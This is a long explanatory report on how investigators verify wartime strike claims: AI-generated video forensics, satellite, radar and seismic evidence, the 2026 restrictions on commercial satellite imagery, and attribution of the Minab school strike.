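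*GeoFidelity-Bench* (Tan, 2026) tested whether image generators can depict a specific street. Six generators were given the names of 112 stretches of street in 25 cities, along with the district and city. Software then compared each generated picture with real photographs of the requested street and of up to four other streets, two of them in the same city. The requested street was the best match for 40% of the generated pictures, compared with 86% for real photographs and a little over 20% expected from guessing.

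The generators had mostly learned what each city looks like. On average, their pictures were almost as similar to another street in the same city as to the requested one, with scores of 0.449 and 0.451. When Tan swapped in the wrong street and district names, the success rate fell only from 40% to 34%. Adding GPS coordinates to the request made little difference. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and make still images, so current video models may reproduce more streets accurately. But the test is easier to pass than a real geolocation, which depends on individual buildings.

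The argument's weak point is its assumption that the forger only types a description. A forger who animates a photograph of the place starts with the right roofline and junction, however obscure the place is.

### The Evin prison clip

The six-second clip that Israel's foreign minister shared in June 2025 is a hard case for location matching, because it showed the right gate at Evin prison and Israel really had bombed that gate. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2025), an investigation of the attack, used satellite images, heat data, interviews and early videos to place the strikes, which destroyed the main entrance, between 11:17 and 12:18 on 23 June.

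It is less clear who published the clip first. Citizen Lab found the clip in a 12:05 post that day by KarNiloufar, the oldest account in the fake network that Citizen Lab attributes to Israel. But the forensics company GetReal traced the earliest version to a Telegram channel called Iran Human Rights Society, according to an Australian Broadcasting Corporation report carried by NZCity as *Video of explosion at Iran's Evin Prison suspected of AI manipulation* (2025).

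Citizen Lab argues that posting the clip while bombs were still falling points to a planned operation. The timing is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the clip was posted 48 minutes after the first strike, and animating a photograph takes only a few minutes. The network also released a second, professionally edited video within an hour of the last strike, which is harder to explain without advance knowledge.

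Hany Farid, a GetReal co-founder who teaches at Berkeley, told the ABC that the clip's image quality was too poor for forensic analysis or for the company's detection models. The gate in the clip matched the one on Google Street View, but this didn't help show that the footage was real, because a forger could have copied the gate from there.

The clip's date gave it away. DW found a photograph of the gate in a Voice of America article from May 2023, apparently taken from an X post that January, and GetReal found that a 2023 photograph matched the clip's first frame. The same tiles were missing from the wall, and the same shrubs were bare. Shrubs at the prison are thick with leaves in summer, including in pictures of the damage from that week. Smaller oddities included a door whose straight lines wobbled after the explosion and a label that read "CAMERA 07" in English.

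Shadows could have provided another check if the photograph was taken in sunshine and the clip had been sharper. When the bombs fell, around midday in late June, a 10-metre pole in Tehran would have cast a shadow of two or three metres. In January, its shadow would never be shorter than about 13 metres.

A careful forger could easily avoid all of these clues. They could choose a photograph taken in summer or add leaves to the shrubs with an image editor. DW notes that turning the picture black and white had already made a reverse image search harder. If the maker had started from an unpublished photograph, the search would have found no match.

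The damage is harder to guess. Human Rights Watch describes a later video that shows a large crater at the north-western corner of the visitors' building, next to the gate. After the strike, only the western side of the gate was standing. A forger who posts during a strike can't know any of this, so investigators can compare where the explosion starts in the clip with where the crater is. This check gets weaker with time, because a forger who makes a clip a week later can copy the real damage.

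### Models that render real streets

A generator animating a single photograph has to fill in whatever is outside the frame, so if the camera turns a corner, the next street is likely to be wrong. Newer models are starting to remove this limitation.

*CityRAG* (Chou, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that looks up Street View pictures along a route and uses them to guide the video it generates. The user's first image sets the weather, light and traffic, while the Street View pictures supply the buildings and roads. In one example, the first image was taken on Westminster Bridge in London. When the virtual camera turned left, the model correctly showed the Houses of Parliament, while Google's Veo generated a made-up view.

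The researchers trained the model on pairs of recordings that showed the same street at different times, so that it learned which parts of a scene stay fixed. It can produce videos several minutes long. It scored 0.61 on a measure of how closely the fixed parts matched the real street, where 1 is a perfect match, and the best rival scored 0.37. It did about as well in London and São Paulo, which were not in its training data, as in the other eight cities. The first image can be an AI-edited picture, such as one with added snow, so a forger could also add leaves to a shrub.

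Seo, Choi and colleagues (2026) applied a similar approach to Seoul in *Grounding World Simulation Models in a Real-World Metropolis*. The Decoder, a technology site, reports that the model draws on 1.2 million street images belonging to the internet company Naver. The model also worked in Busan and in Ann Arbor, Michigan, without further training.

These models are not yet good tools for faking a strike. A score of 0.61 still allows for many wrong windows or signs, and both models show the view from the street, not from a drone. Chou and colleagues' videos are only 480 pixels high, and the training data contains no night, rain or snow. The team needed Google's permission to use the Street View data, but a government could use its own drone photographs of an area without anyone's permission. To fake footage from the air, a forger might only need to animate a single overhead picture.

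Such models also make it less reliable to check a clip against footage from a second angle. Chou and colleagues report that separately generated videos of a place remain consistent with each other, so a forger could produce two clips in which all the buildings match. Matching the explosions would probably be harder, because each clip takes its moving objects from its own first image. Investigators with footage from two angles should therefore compare the shape of the smoke and the order of the flashes as well as the background.

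A location match would be weaker evidence that a clip is real if more fakes were made from photographs. Suppose, as an invented example, that 90% of real clips match the claimed place, along with 90% of fakes made from photographs and 3% of fakes made from typed descriptions. If a tenth of fakes are made from photographs, about 12% of all fakes match, so a real clip is about 8 times as likely to match as a fake. If nine-tenths are made from photographs, about 81% of all fakes match, and a real clip is only 1.1 times as likely to match.

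A clear mismatch between footage and its claimed place or time still discredits the claim. The two pylons in Tehran would have disproved the Fordo caption whether someone had filmed the video on a phone or generated it with AI.

### Nothing to match at sea

Open water has no roads, rooflines or ridges, so geolocation can do very little with most of the American boat-strike clips. A frame a few hundred metres wide looks much the same five kilometres from a beach as it does 500 kilometres out, so it can't show whether a boat was in international waters, which begin 12 nautical miles (about 22 kilometres) from the coast. Geolocation also can't expose a synthetic clip of a boat at sea, because the background has no landmarks to compare with a real place.

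Shadows are of limited help in locating footage of a boat at sea. Bellingcat's *Shadow Finder*, a free tool, takes a shadow, a date and a time, and maps everywhere on Earth where that shadow could occur, which forms a ring. For a sun 34° above the horizon, the ring would be about 33,000 kilometres long, and a one-degree error in the elevation would move it by about 110 kilometres. The tool can rule out a claimed location, but it can't distinguish Venezuelan waters from the high seas next to them. Measuring the sun's compass direction as well would narrow the ring to a small area, but a clip of a boat on open water shows no landmark from which to find north. An infrared picture of a moving boat may have no usable shadow.

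Without the aircraft's own position data, outsiders need other evidence. For the strike of 6 November 2025, a witness's phone video of the smoke is potentially more useful than Hegseth's clip, because the witness was on land, at a spot other people can find on a map. One such video gives the direction of the smoke, which can be drawn as a line across the water. A second video, shot from further along the coast, would give another line, and the boat would be near the point where they cross. If the smoke were 20 kilometres away, a 5° error in measuring one of the directions would move that line by less than two kilometres at that distance.

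## Satellites and other instruments as independent checks

Once investigators know roughly where and when a strike reportedly happened, they can look for traces that neither side's cameras recorded. Satellites can photograph the damage, measure it with radar or detect the heat of a fire, and ground instruments can pick up the shaking and sound. A propagandist can make a convincing clip in minutes but can't easily change what a European satellite records on its next pass. However, each instrument tests only part of a strike claim, and during the 2026 Iran war most journalists lost access to the sharpest satellite images for months.

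### What each instrument records

| Instrument | Finest detail | Usual wait | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial optical satellites | 30 to 50 cm | Hours | Anything under cloud, at night or beneath an intact roof |
| Sentinel-2 (European, public, optical) | 10 m | Up to about 5 days | The same, plus most damage to small objects |
| Sentinel-1 (European, public, radar) | About 5 by 20 m | 6 to 12 days | Small damage, and the cause of any change |
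| Thermal fire detection | 375 m to 1 km | Hours | Strikes that start no lasting fire |
| Seismic stations | A few km, if close by | Minutes | Small or distant explosions |
| Infrasound stations | Varies with the wind | Minutes | Explosions whose sound the wind carries away |

An optical satellite's resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. At 50 cm resolution, a five-metre hole in a roof is ten pixels wide, but it fills only a quarter of a Sentinel-2 pixel. Sentinel-2 partly makes up for this by recording infrared bands in which burnt ground stands out. Analysts compare pictures from before and after a strike to show that the damage happened between the two dates. If a warehouse is intact on 1 March and flattened on 6 March, the pictures can't show which day it fell or who hit it.

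Frequent pictures narrow that gap. Planet Labs, a Californian company, has more than 200 satellites that can photograph most of the Earth's land about once a day, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026). Daily coverage of land does little to help verify the boat strikes on the open sea. A 30-foot boat would fill less than one Sentinel-2 pixel and would probably have sunk or drifted away before a satellite passed over.

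Radar satellites send microwave pulses and measure the echo, so they work at night and through cloud and smoke. A building's wall and the ground in front of it form a corner that reflects much of the pulse back to the satellite. When the building collapses, the echo usually changes. But rain, parked lorries and random noise also change the echo, and software has to distinguish these changes from those caused by damage.

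Suppose the echo from one patch of a city averaged 100 units over 20 passes, typically varying by 10, and then fell to 70. A standard statistical test (a t-test) that flagged this patch after one new pass would also flag about 8,500 of every million undamaged patches by chance. If the echo averaged 70 over four new passes, false alarms would fall to about 17 per million. But at one pass every 12 days, four passes would take more than a month.

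Thermal sensors flag patches of ground that are much hotter than their surroundings. A patch 375 metres on a side covers 14 hectares, but a far smaller fire can still trigger a detection because it is so hot. Investigators need other evidence to tell a bombed fuel depot from an accidental fire or a refinery gas flare.

### Explosions that seismometers recorded in Ukraine

An explosion sends two main kinds of wave through the ground. P waves, which squeeze the rock, travel faster than S waves, which shake it from side to side. At typical speeds of 6 and 3.5 kilometres a second, the delay between them gives the distance:

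*distance in km = delay in seconds × (6 × 3.5) ÷ (6 − 3.5)*

A ten-second delay therefore puts the explosion about 84 kilometres away. Sound would take about four minutes to travel that far through the air. This sound includes infrasound, which is too low for people to hear and can travel hundreds of kilometres.

Dando, Goertz-Allmann and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying attacks in the Russia–Ukraine conflict using seismic array data*, used 24 seismometers near Malyn, about 100 kilometres north-west of Kyiv, to locate explosions. The seismometers are part of the international network that monitors for nuclear tests. The team's software looked for sudden jumps, where the shaking over 0.3 seconds was much stronger than the average over 3 seconds. For every point on a map grid, it shifted the 24 recordings by the time waves from that point would take to reach each sensor, then added them together.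 The jumps line up best for the point where the explosion happened.

The software detected 1,282 explosions between 24 February and 3 November 2022, in an area of about 300 by 222 kilometres. It detected an average of 29 a day up to the end of March, with a peak of 64 on 7 March. It detected only two on 1 April, the day before reports that Russian troops had left the Kyiv region. For explosions within 100 kilometres of the sensors, the locations were accurate to within five kilometres and the times to within a second. On all but three days up to the end of March, the software detected more explosions than were listed in a public database of reported attacks.

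One attack shows how this could help check a strike claim. On 20 May the mayor of Malyn announced a missile attack on the town, and Russia's defence ministry said it had deliberately hit the railway station. Almost four hours before the mayor spoke, the system had recorded three explosions 12 seconds apart. Its automatic location was 1.4 kilometres from the crater, and an analyst working through the signals by hand got within 100 metres. This is good evidence, independent of either side's word, of the time, place and number of explosions.

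The total of 1,282 explosions is not a count of attacks. At 29 a day, the system detected about 1,040 of them in the first 36 days, which leaves about 240 for the next seven months, or 1.1 a day. In the 54 days before the invasion, it had detected 53 explosions from quarries and mines, almost the same rate. Dando and colleagues note that some mining resumed after the Russians withdrew, so many of the later detections may well be quarry blasts. The largest explosions in the catalogue came from quarries.

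The software also mistook some distant earthquakes for local explosions and confused explosions that came in quick succession, so the team screened the results by hand. The software missed small explosions far from the sensors, such as those around Chernihiv, 170 kilometres away. Estimates of explosive size were very rough. For an air strike on Chernihiv, they ranged from 352 to 3,083 kilograms of TNT, a range too wide to identify the weapon. The team found matching sound waves for only 29% of the explosions, though some others appeared only in the sound data.

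Few war zones have a dense array of seismometers. The global network designed to detect nuclear tests from thousands of kilometres away has only a little over 200 seismic and infrasound stations. A single missile strike in most countries would probably go undetected, so a lack of seismic evidence is rarely a reason to doubt a strike.

### How the sharpest pictures disappeared

In the first week of the Iran war, news organisations used commercial satellite pictures to report damage before governments described it. CNN, for example, showed the wrecked operations centre in Kuwait where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members. Satellite pictures were also central to the investigation of the school strike in Minab.

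On 6 March Planet told customers that it would delay new pictures of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones by four days. Customers had usually received them within hours, according to Al-Monitor. Planet then extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran and nearby allied bases. CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026) dates that notice to 9 March, while Columbia Journalism Review dates it to 11 March. On 4 April Planet began withholding pictures of the region indefinitely, including those it had taken since about 8 March. It then released pictures case by case when it judged them urgent or in the public interest, which TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* (2026) calls "managed distribution".

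Planet's account of the government's role changed. In March a spokesperson said that the 14-day delay was "Planet's decision" and that no government had required it, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. In April the company told customers that the US government had asked all providers to withhold pictures "voluntarily". Both times it gave much the same reason, that Iran might use the pictures to attack American and allied forces or civilians.

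Vantor, the other big American provider, limits who can order new pictures or buy existing ones of areas where allied forces are operating or adversaries are attacking. It says it makes these decisions itself, but the Washington Post reported that both companies had complied with government requests. Vantor at first promised not to delay pictures of Iran for journalists in its news programme, though it has never given news outlets pictures of American or allied forces. Its occasional releases from the Gulf stopped within days.

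Since 1992 every American satellite-imaging company has needed a licence, which lets the US government order it to withhold pictures for national security, a power called shutter control. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the government has never formally used this power. In 2001 the Pentagon instead bought all the available capacity of the only commercial satellite that could photograph Afghanistan in high resolution. Under a 2020 update to the rules, any restriction must apply to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary", but this limit doesn't apply when the government asks a company to withhold pictures voluntarily.

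A company may still find such a request hard to refuse. Defence and intelligence contracts brought in nearly 60% of Planet's revenue in the quarter before the April announcement, according to Michigan Public's *How governments have tried to hide information about the Iran war online* (2026), an NPR report.

Sam Lair, who studies weapons proliferation at the James Martin Center, accepted the case for a delay but not for an indefinite hold. "A two-week delay solves the targeting problem," he told Columbia Journalism Review, and he guessed that the real motive was embarrassment at what the pictures had revealed. His claim about targeting is a little too strong, because a two-week-old picture could still show Iran which buildings its missiles had missed. But Iran was already publishing its own sharp pictures of American bases, so the hold can't have hidden much of that damage from Iran. There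 is no evidence that Iran used pictures from any American company.

Planet's chief executive, Will Marshall, told investors in June that people had "mis-characterized" the hold. According to Altagrove's *Planet reports 42% increase in Q1 revenue* (2026), he said that core customers still had immediate access and that the concern was publication. His account answers the complaint that Planet had stopped supplying imagery, but it confirms that the hold mainly affected the people who check official claims in public.

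Delays in getting satellite images matter most in the first few days after a strike, when governments are still arguing over what happened. Carlos Gonzalez, Bellingcat's head of research, said in GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) that without recent images his team had to qualify its findings more carefully. Older images could still help the team work out where a video was filmed.

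It is unclear how long the hold lasted. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported on 5 July that Planet had lifted it after nearly four months and restored the archive. The same day, Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026) described newly released Planet pictures of Iranian military sites. But *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarised a November *New York Times* video that describes restrictions across the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places where no American forces are officially based. Euronews' 30 November report in Hungarian, *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026), also says the restrictions affect Gaza and southern Lebanon, where the pictures help people assess civilian harm.

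Planet may have imposed a second hold, or the July release may have been partial. Abdel-Ghani's article includes a Planet picture of a Saudi airport from 18 September, so some recent pictures were available.

The restrictions could become more formal. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the industry, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026). Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the US Office of Space Commerce, says in the same report that China could easily supply pictures of the same areas.

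### What investigators used instead

Some investigators bought pictures elsewhere. Airbus, the European aerospace company, charges a few hundred dollars for one, and resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany offer pictures from other countries' satellites. Jassem notes in *Iran war has shown the world the limits of US satellite dominance* that Chinese companies now have one of the largest commercial fleets outside the United States. But investigators who depend on those companies are subject to Beijing's influence instead of Washington's, and the United States has sanctioned three Chinese firms for supplying pictures to Iran.

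Others used free satellite data. In April Bellingcat released a tool that uses Sentinel-1 radar to look for damage across Iran and the Gulf. NASA's Terra satellite showed fires in the United Arab Emirates on 16 March. The *New York Times* used pictures from Copernicus, the European programme that includes the Sentinel satellites, to show how Israel was destroying towns in southern Lebanon.

Combining several weak sources can make up for some of the lost detail. To investigate Israeli strikes on oil depots in Tehran, the journalist Chris Osieck and his colleagues modelled the smoke and wind with data from weather and environmental satellites. They matched the results to social media videos they had geolocated from several angles. When they needed a sharper image, their magazine bought one from Airbus.

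### Checking Iran's pictures of American bases

Iranian state-affiliated news agencies posted sharp satellite pictures throughout the war that supposedly showed damage to American bases. Iran had an obvious motive to exaggerate. The Washington Post tested the pictures before it used them, in an investigation carried as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (2026):

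1. Reporters geolocated 128 pictures to confirm that they showed the places named in the captions.
2. They compared these with Sentinel-2 pictures in several colour and infrared bands, and with sharper Planet pictures where they could. Few Planet pictures from after 8 March were available.
3. They accepted 109 pictures and dropped 19 because the comparison was inconclusive.
4. Where they had no sharp picture to compare, they counted only one damaged structure, even if the Iranian picture seemed to show several.
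5. They searched Planet's pictures separately and found 10 damaged structures that Iran had not shown.
6. Two outside analysts reviewed the results.

The final count was 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites, far more than the US government had acknowledged. The reporters found no sign that Iran had manipulated any of the pictures. Even if all 19 rejected pictures were fake, at least 85% of the set would be genuine.

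The test worked because it didn't rely on Iran's honesty. Iran supplied the detail, and a European satellite that Iran doesn't control confirmed that something had changed at the same spot. But 10-metre pixels are too coarse to confirm every detail, and the count combines damaged and destroyed structures, even though a building with a hole in its roof may be back in use within weeks.

Iran also chose which pictures to publish, and it had little reason to include its misses. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel who reviewed the pictures for the Post, said the attacks were precise, with "no random craters indicating misses". The absence of misses in pictures Iran selected is weak evidence of accuracy. The reporters' own search of Planet's pictures was a better check on what Iran had left out, but it could cover little beyond the first nine days of the war.

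US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, declined to comment on a detailed summary of the Post's findings. A military spokesperson disputed that the damage was extensive but gave no specifics. Other counts cover different periods and use different rules. The *New York Times* found strikes at 14 sites early in the war, and CNN later counted 16. Ara's *The military cost of the Iran war for the United States* cites a BBC count of 20. These counts are not fully independent, because several news organisations started from the same Iranian pictures, but they make it very likely that Iran hit more than a dozen sites.

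### False satellite pictures

The Post's result doesn't mean that wartime satellite pictures are generally safe to trust. וולמן (2026), in *לא רק טילים ומטוסים* (roughly, "Not only missiles and planes"), describes AI-manipulated satellite pictures and decoy targets as part of the deception in the same war. Overhead pictures are easy to fake because a forger can take a real one from a public map and use an image editor to add craters and scorch marks.

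Searching the archive is a good way to catch this. If a supposedly new picture has every parked car in the same position as one from last year, someone has probably retouched the old one. Shadows can also show the season. At 10:30 solar time in Bahrain, a 10-metre mast casts a shadow of about 8.5 metres at the end of February but less than 4 metres in late June. At 50 cm a pixel, the difference is about nine pixels.

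An image from a second satellite can show whether the claimed damage is real. If someone edits craters onto a picture of a hangar 60 metres square, Sentinel-2's next clear image will still show the hangar intact across 36 pixels. An eight-metre radar dome fills only half a pixel, so a faked image of its destruction could easily be judged inconclusive. Forgers are therefore safest faking strikes on small, valuable objects, such as radars and parked missile launchers. Investigators need sharp commercial images to settle those cases, but the 2026 restrictions made them unavailable for most strikes after the first nine days.

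They can also ask the company named in the credit whether it took the picture, and when. Satellites follow predictable orbits, so a picture is fake or mislabelled if the satellite was on the other side of the world at the stated time.

None of these checks helps with a decoy, because every satellite photographs the same dummy aircraft or empty barracks. Cancian suggested that American commanders might have made abandoned parts of their bases look occupied, so that Iran would waste missiles on them. Some of the 217 damaged structures could be buildings that the Americans wanted Iran to hit.

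## Who fired: the Minab school strike

Attribution, or establishing which force carried out a strike, takes more than showing that the strike happened, because the damage looks much the same whoever caused it. Investigators also need to know what weapon was used, who owns it and who was attacking the area at the time.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed at least 156 people, most of them children. There was little doubt that the school had been hit, but the American president blamed Iran, and the most useful early video came from an Iranian news agency. The evidence that the United States was responsible is now very strong, although the Pentagon still does not seem to have published its own findings.

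### The first week

The missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school between 10:30 and 11:30 a.m., during classes. Iran's foreign minister posted photographs of the ruins on X the same day. According to Iran Today, an anonymous website, the Washington Post verified a video of debris, smoke and a partly collapsed wall, and the reported death toll rose from 5 to 85 within hours. Iran had shut down most of the internet, so nearly everything else came through state media. These pictures showed that a school had been destroyed, but they would have looked much the same if an Iranian missile had gone astray.

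On 2 March General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, told reporters, "The first shooters at sea were Tomahawks unleashed by the United States Navy." His statement showed that American ships fired these long-range cruise missiles at the start of the war, but not that they fired any at Minab.

NPR (2026) was the first to report on satellite images from Planet, taken before the company restricted its pictures of the region. The damage they showed suggested a precision strike on several buildings in one compound, which had been a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Seven buildings were damaged, including a health clinic. Older images showed that a wall separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016, and another around the clinic in 2023 or 2024.

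Seven accurate hits are hard to explain as one stray missile, and the walls suggested that the attacker had used an old map. But the pictures could not show who the attacker was, and Israel, which also has precise weapons, was bombing Iran that day too. The *New York Times* and CNN concluded on 5 and 6 March that the United States was probably responsible, partly because of what American officials had said about where their forces were operating.

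On 7 March Donald Trump told reporters on Air Force One, without offering evidence, that the strike "was done by Iran", whose munitions "have no accuracy whatsoever". Pete Hegseth, standing next to him, said that the US was investigating but that "the only side that targets civilians is Iran", and he offered no evidence either.

### A clip from an interested party

The next day Mehr, a semi-official Iranian news agency, posted a seven-second video of a missile diving into a building. Mehr captioned it as the moment "Israeli and American terrorists struck" the school, but according to NPR, the building was probably the clinic, and smoke was already rising from the direction of the school. Some news reports also treated the building as the school. For example, Sky News' *New evidence challenges Trump claim about deadly girls school strike* (2026) says the video suggests a Tomahawk "hit the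 school".

Bellingcat's researchers were the first to geolocate the clip. Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero (2026), in *Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls’ school*, describe the three checks they made:

1. They matched trees, buildings, walls, power poles and cables to satellite images, which showed that the camera was pointing towards the school.
2. They used shadows to test whether the time of day fitted the reported time of the attack.
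3. They looked for signs of AI generation or other alteration and found none.

NPR placed the camera in a housing development under construction across the street and recognised the sign at the clinic's entrance. The Associated Press' *New footage raises likelihood the US struck an Iranian school* describes a separate match based on a flat-roofed building, power lines and vehicles. Sky News also geolocated the clip.

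Mehr had an obvious interest in blaming the United States, and it published the clip eight days after the strike, which was enough time to fake it. But the location checks didn't depend on Mehr's honesty, because anyone could compare the clip with pictures from an American satellite company.

These checks were weaker than some of the coverage implied. NPR argued that AI-generated videos rarely contain details of a little-known place, but a forger could have animated a photograph taken from the building site. The lack of visible errors is also weak evidence that the clip is real. The damaged clinic in the satellite images is better evidence, although NPR had reported the damage before the clip appeared.

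The mismatch between the clip and its caption is modest evidence that the clip is real, because someone faking proof that an American missile hit the school would probably have shown the missile hitting it. The strongest support came three days later, when a preliminary US military inquiry reportedly found that American forces had hit the school. The investigators had their own records and did not need Mehr's clip.

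### Identifying a missile from its shape and its fragments

Analysts identify a missile in flight from the proportions of its body and the position of its wings, tail fins and engine. A Tomahawk is a plain cylinder about 5.6 metres long, with short straight wings partway along and its engine inside the body. Some Iranian cruise missiles have the engine outside the body.

A Tomahawk flies at roughly 880 kilometres an hour, or 244 metres a second, so in a video with 30 frames a second it moves about eight metres between frames, more than its own length. Even a clear phone video will show the missile in only a few frames, and it will be blurred in most of them.

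Geolocation gives the distance from the camera to the target, which analysts can use to estimate the missile's size. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the missile is 250 metres away and spans 1.3 degrees of the camera's view. It must be at least 250 × tan 1.3°, or 5.7 metres, long. It could be longer if it is pointing partly towards the camera. This measurement can rule out a small rocket, but it can't distinguish two cruise missiles of similar size.

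Trevor Ball, a Bellingcat researcher, identified the missile in the Mehr clip as a Tomahawk. The Washington Post showed the footage to eight munitions experts, according to The Online Citizen's *US Tomahawk missile linked to Iran school strike* (2026). Jeffrey Lewis, a professor of global security at Middlebury College, told NPR that the missile looked consistent with a Tomahawk and did not match known Iranian designs, but that the video's quality made a precise identification difficult. John Gilbert of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation said that the footage "conclusively shows" a Tomahawk. All these experts were looking at the same few blurred frames, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had seen a different video.

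Fragments can identify a weapon more precisely because manufacturers mark their parts. An investigator reads any company name, serial number or contract code, then compares the part with photographs of remnants that others have already identified. On 9 March the *New York Times* did this with pictures of missile parts that Iran's state broadcaster had published. The pictures showed a component made by Globe Motors, a circuit board, and serial numbers in a format the US Defense Department uses.

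The reference photographs came from the Open Source Munitions Portal, a public database of weapon fragments found in conflict zones. The portal's *Fragments of U.S.-Made Missile Seen in Photos Taken by Iran* explains that the Globe Motors part and the circuit board matched remnants of Tomahawks photographed in Yemen. It repeats the *Times*'s caveat that nobody could confirm where the fragments in Iran's photos had been found.

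The caveat is important because fragments can be moved. The photographs are good evidence of what the parts are, but much weaker evidence of where they landed. The US fired Tomahawks at the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group that Iran backs, so Iran could have obtained real debris without any Tomahawk landing in Minab, though there is no sign that it did. A more likely problem is that someone picked up parts from the base and displayed them near the school, in which case the photographs would not help identify the missile that hit the school.

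### Two waves of missiles

Bellingcat's *Two Waves of Bombing*, published on 27 March, analyses further videos. It reports that the first, filmed from just over 2.5 kilometres away, shows at least ten missiles hitting the area. At that distance a Tomahawk would be about four pixels long in an ordinary phone video, so the footage is useful for counting explosions but is poor evidence of which weapons were used.

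The strikes came in two waves roughly an hour apart, according to a summary in MiGFlug's *Two Waves Over Minab* (2026). That fits an earlier *Times* analysis, which found that missiles hit the base again within about two hours of the first strikes. Bellingcat examined shadows in social media footage of the damaged school, and they suggested that the first wave had hit it.

Shadows change enough in an hour for this method to work. In Minab on that date, the shadow of a 10-metre pole shortens from about 8.6 metres at 10:30 to about 7.1 metres at 11:30, and its direction swings by about 23 degrees. A video of the school in ruins, with shadows from before the second wave, would show that the first wave destroyed it.

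The two waves make the Mehr clip slightly harder to interpret. The smoke over the school shows that the clip was filmed after the first hit there, but not how long after. If the clip shows the second wave, its missile arrived about an hour after the one that hit the school. The clip would then be weaker evidence of what weapon hit the school, but it would still show that the United States was attacking the same compound that morning.

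### Testing the other explanations

The main alternatives to a US strike were an accidental Iranian strike and an Israeli one. A calculation with invented numbers shows how the satellite images and the clip each help identify who fired. It assumes that both are genuine, and that an analyst initially favors neither the United States nor Israel and gives an Iranian accident a 20% chance.

| | United States | Israel | Iranian accident |
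|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Chance of seven precise hits, if this is the explanation | 50% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Probability after the satellite images | 49.9% | 49.9% | 0.2% |
| Chance of a clip of a Tomahawk hitting the next building | 50% | 2% | 2% |
| Probability after the clip | 96% | 4% | Under 0.1% |

The satellite images nearly rule out the accident but don't show whether the United States or Israel fired. The clip points to the United States, because Israel has no known Tomahawks. The remaining 4% is the chance that Israel hit the school while American missiles were hitting the base beside it, which the clip doesn't rule out.

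Trump then offered a different explanation, saying on 9 March that "numerous other nations have Tomahawks" and that Iran did too. When PolitiFact asked the White House for evidence that Iran had bombed the school, a spokesperson pointed to these remarks. Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero list Japan, the United Kingdom, Australia and the Netherlands as other countries with the missile, but none of them was fighting in this war. PolitiFact called the claim that Iran has Tomahawks unproven.

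Even if Iran had somehow acquired a few of these cruise missiles, it would have had to fire them at its own base while the US Navy was launching the same missile at Iran. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Trump's first account. On 7 March he blamed Iran on the grounds that its weapons are inaccurate, but two days later he said it might own one of the most accurate cruise missiles in service.

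In September, a UN fact-finding mission rejected a third possibility, that the United States was aiming at the base and missed. Its investigators interviewed 73 people and examined satellite images, videos, photographs and weapon remains, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes* (2026). They counted seven detonation points across the school and the base, with direct hits on the centre of the school, and concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact". They found that one missile hit the lower floor and that soon after, a second hit the upper floor, where children had moved.

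The mission relied partly on statements by Iranian officials, but Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the mission also found Iran's government had committed crimes against humanity against its own people. The US State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

An attacker can aim at a building without knowing that it is a school. The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the strike was a war crime because it was indiscriminate, and said that the failure to update the targeting database "went beyond mere negligence". By 17 November, the question of who fired had largely given way to whether the strike was legal. Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) attribute the strike to the United States in their title, *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, and examine whether it broke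 the laws of war.

### What the American inquiry found, according to leaks

Almost everything the public knows about the US military's inquiry comes from anonymous officials. On 11 March The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026) reported the preliminary finding that an American Tomahawk had hit the school. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, had identified the building to Central Command as a military target. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, also described a "targeting error". NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) cited an official who said the military had opened a formal investigation after its preliminary assessment found the US at fault.

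These leaks deserve more weight than most anonymous claims because they went against the interests of the officials' own government and several news organisations obtained them. They also connected the United States to the school itself, while the videos had connected it only to the building next door.

CNN later reported that the military had suspected its own forces even earlier. In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen cites three sources who said that two stages of a standard damage assessment had pointed to the United States within a week. Trump blamed Iran exactly a week after the strike, and it is unclear whether he had seen the assessment by then.

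Officials then repeatedly described the inquiry as nearly finished:

- On 19 May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that it was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).
- In June a source told NBC that Central Command had completed its part. NBC News' *Pentagon investigation into Iran school strike being finalized* also quotes Trump, who said "Mistakes are made; war is nasty" and that a report could come out the next day.
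- In July CNN reported that commanders had still not ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, a review of the intelligence behind the strike.
- On 15 October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November.
- On 20 October Hegseth told reporters that the investigation was continuing and that the Pentagon would release the results when the time came.

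Trump's position also went back and forth. Around the end of June, after the "mistakes are made" remark, he said he had not yet read the report and still saw no reason to think the US was responsible, according to an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

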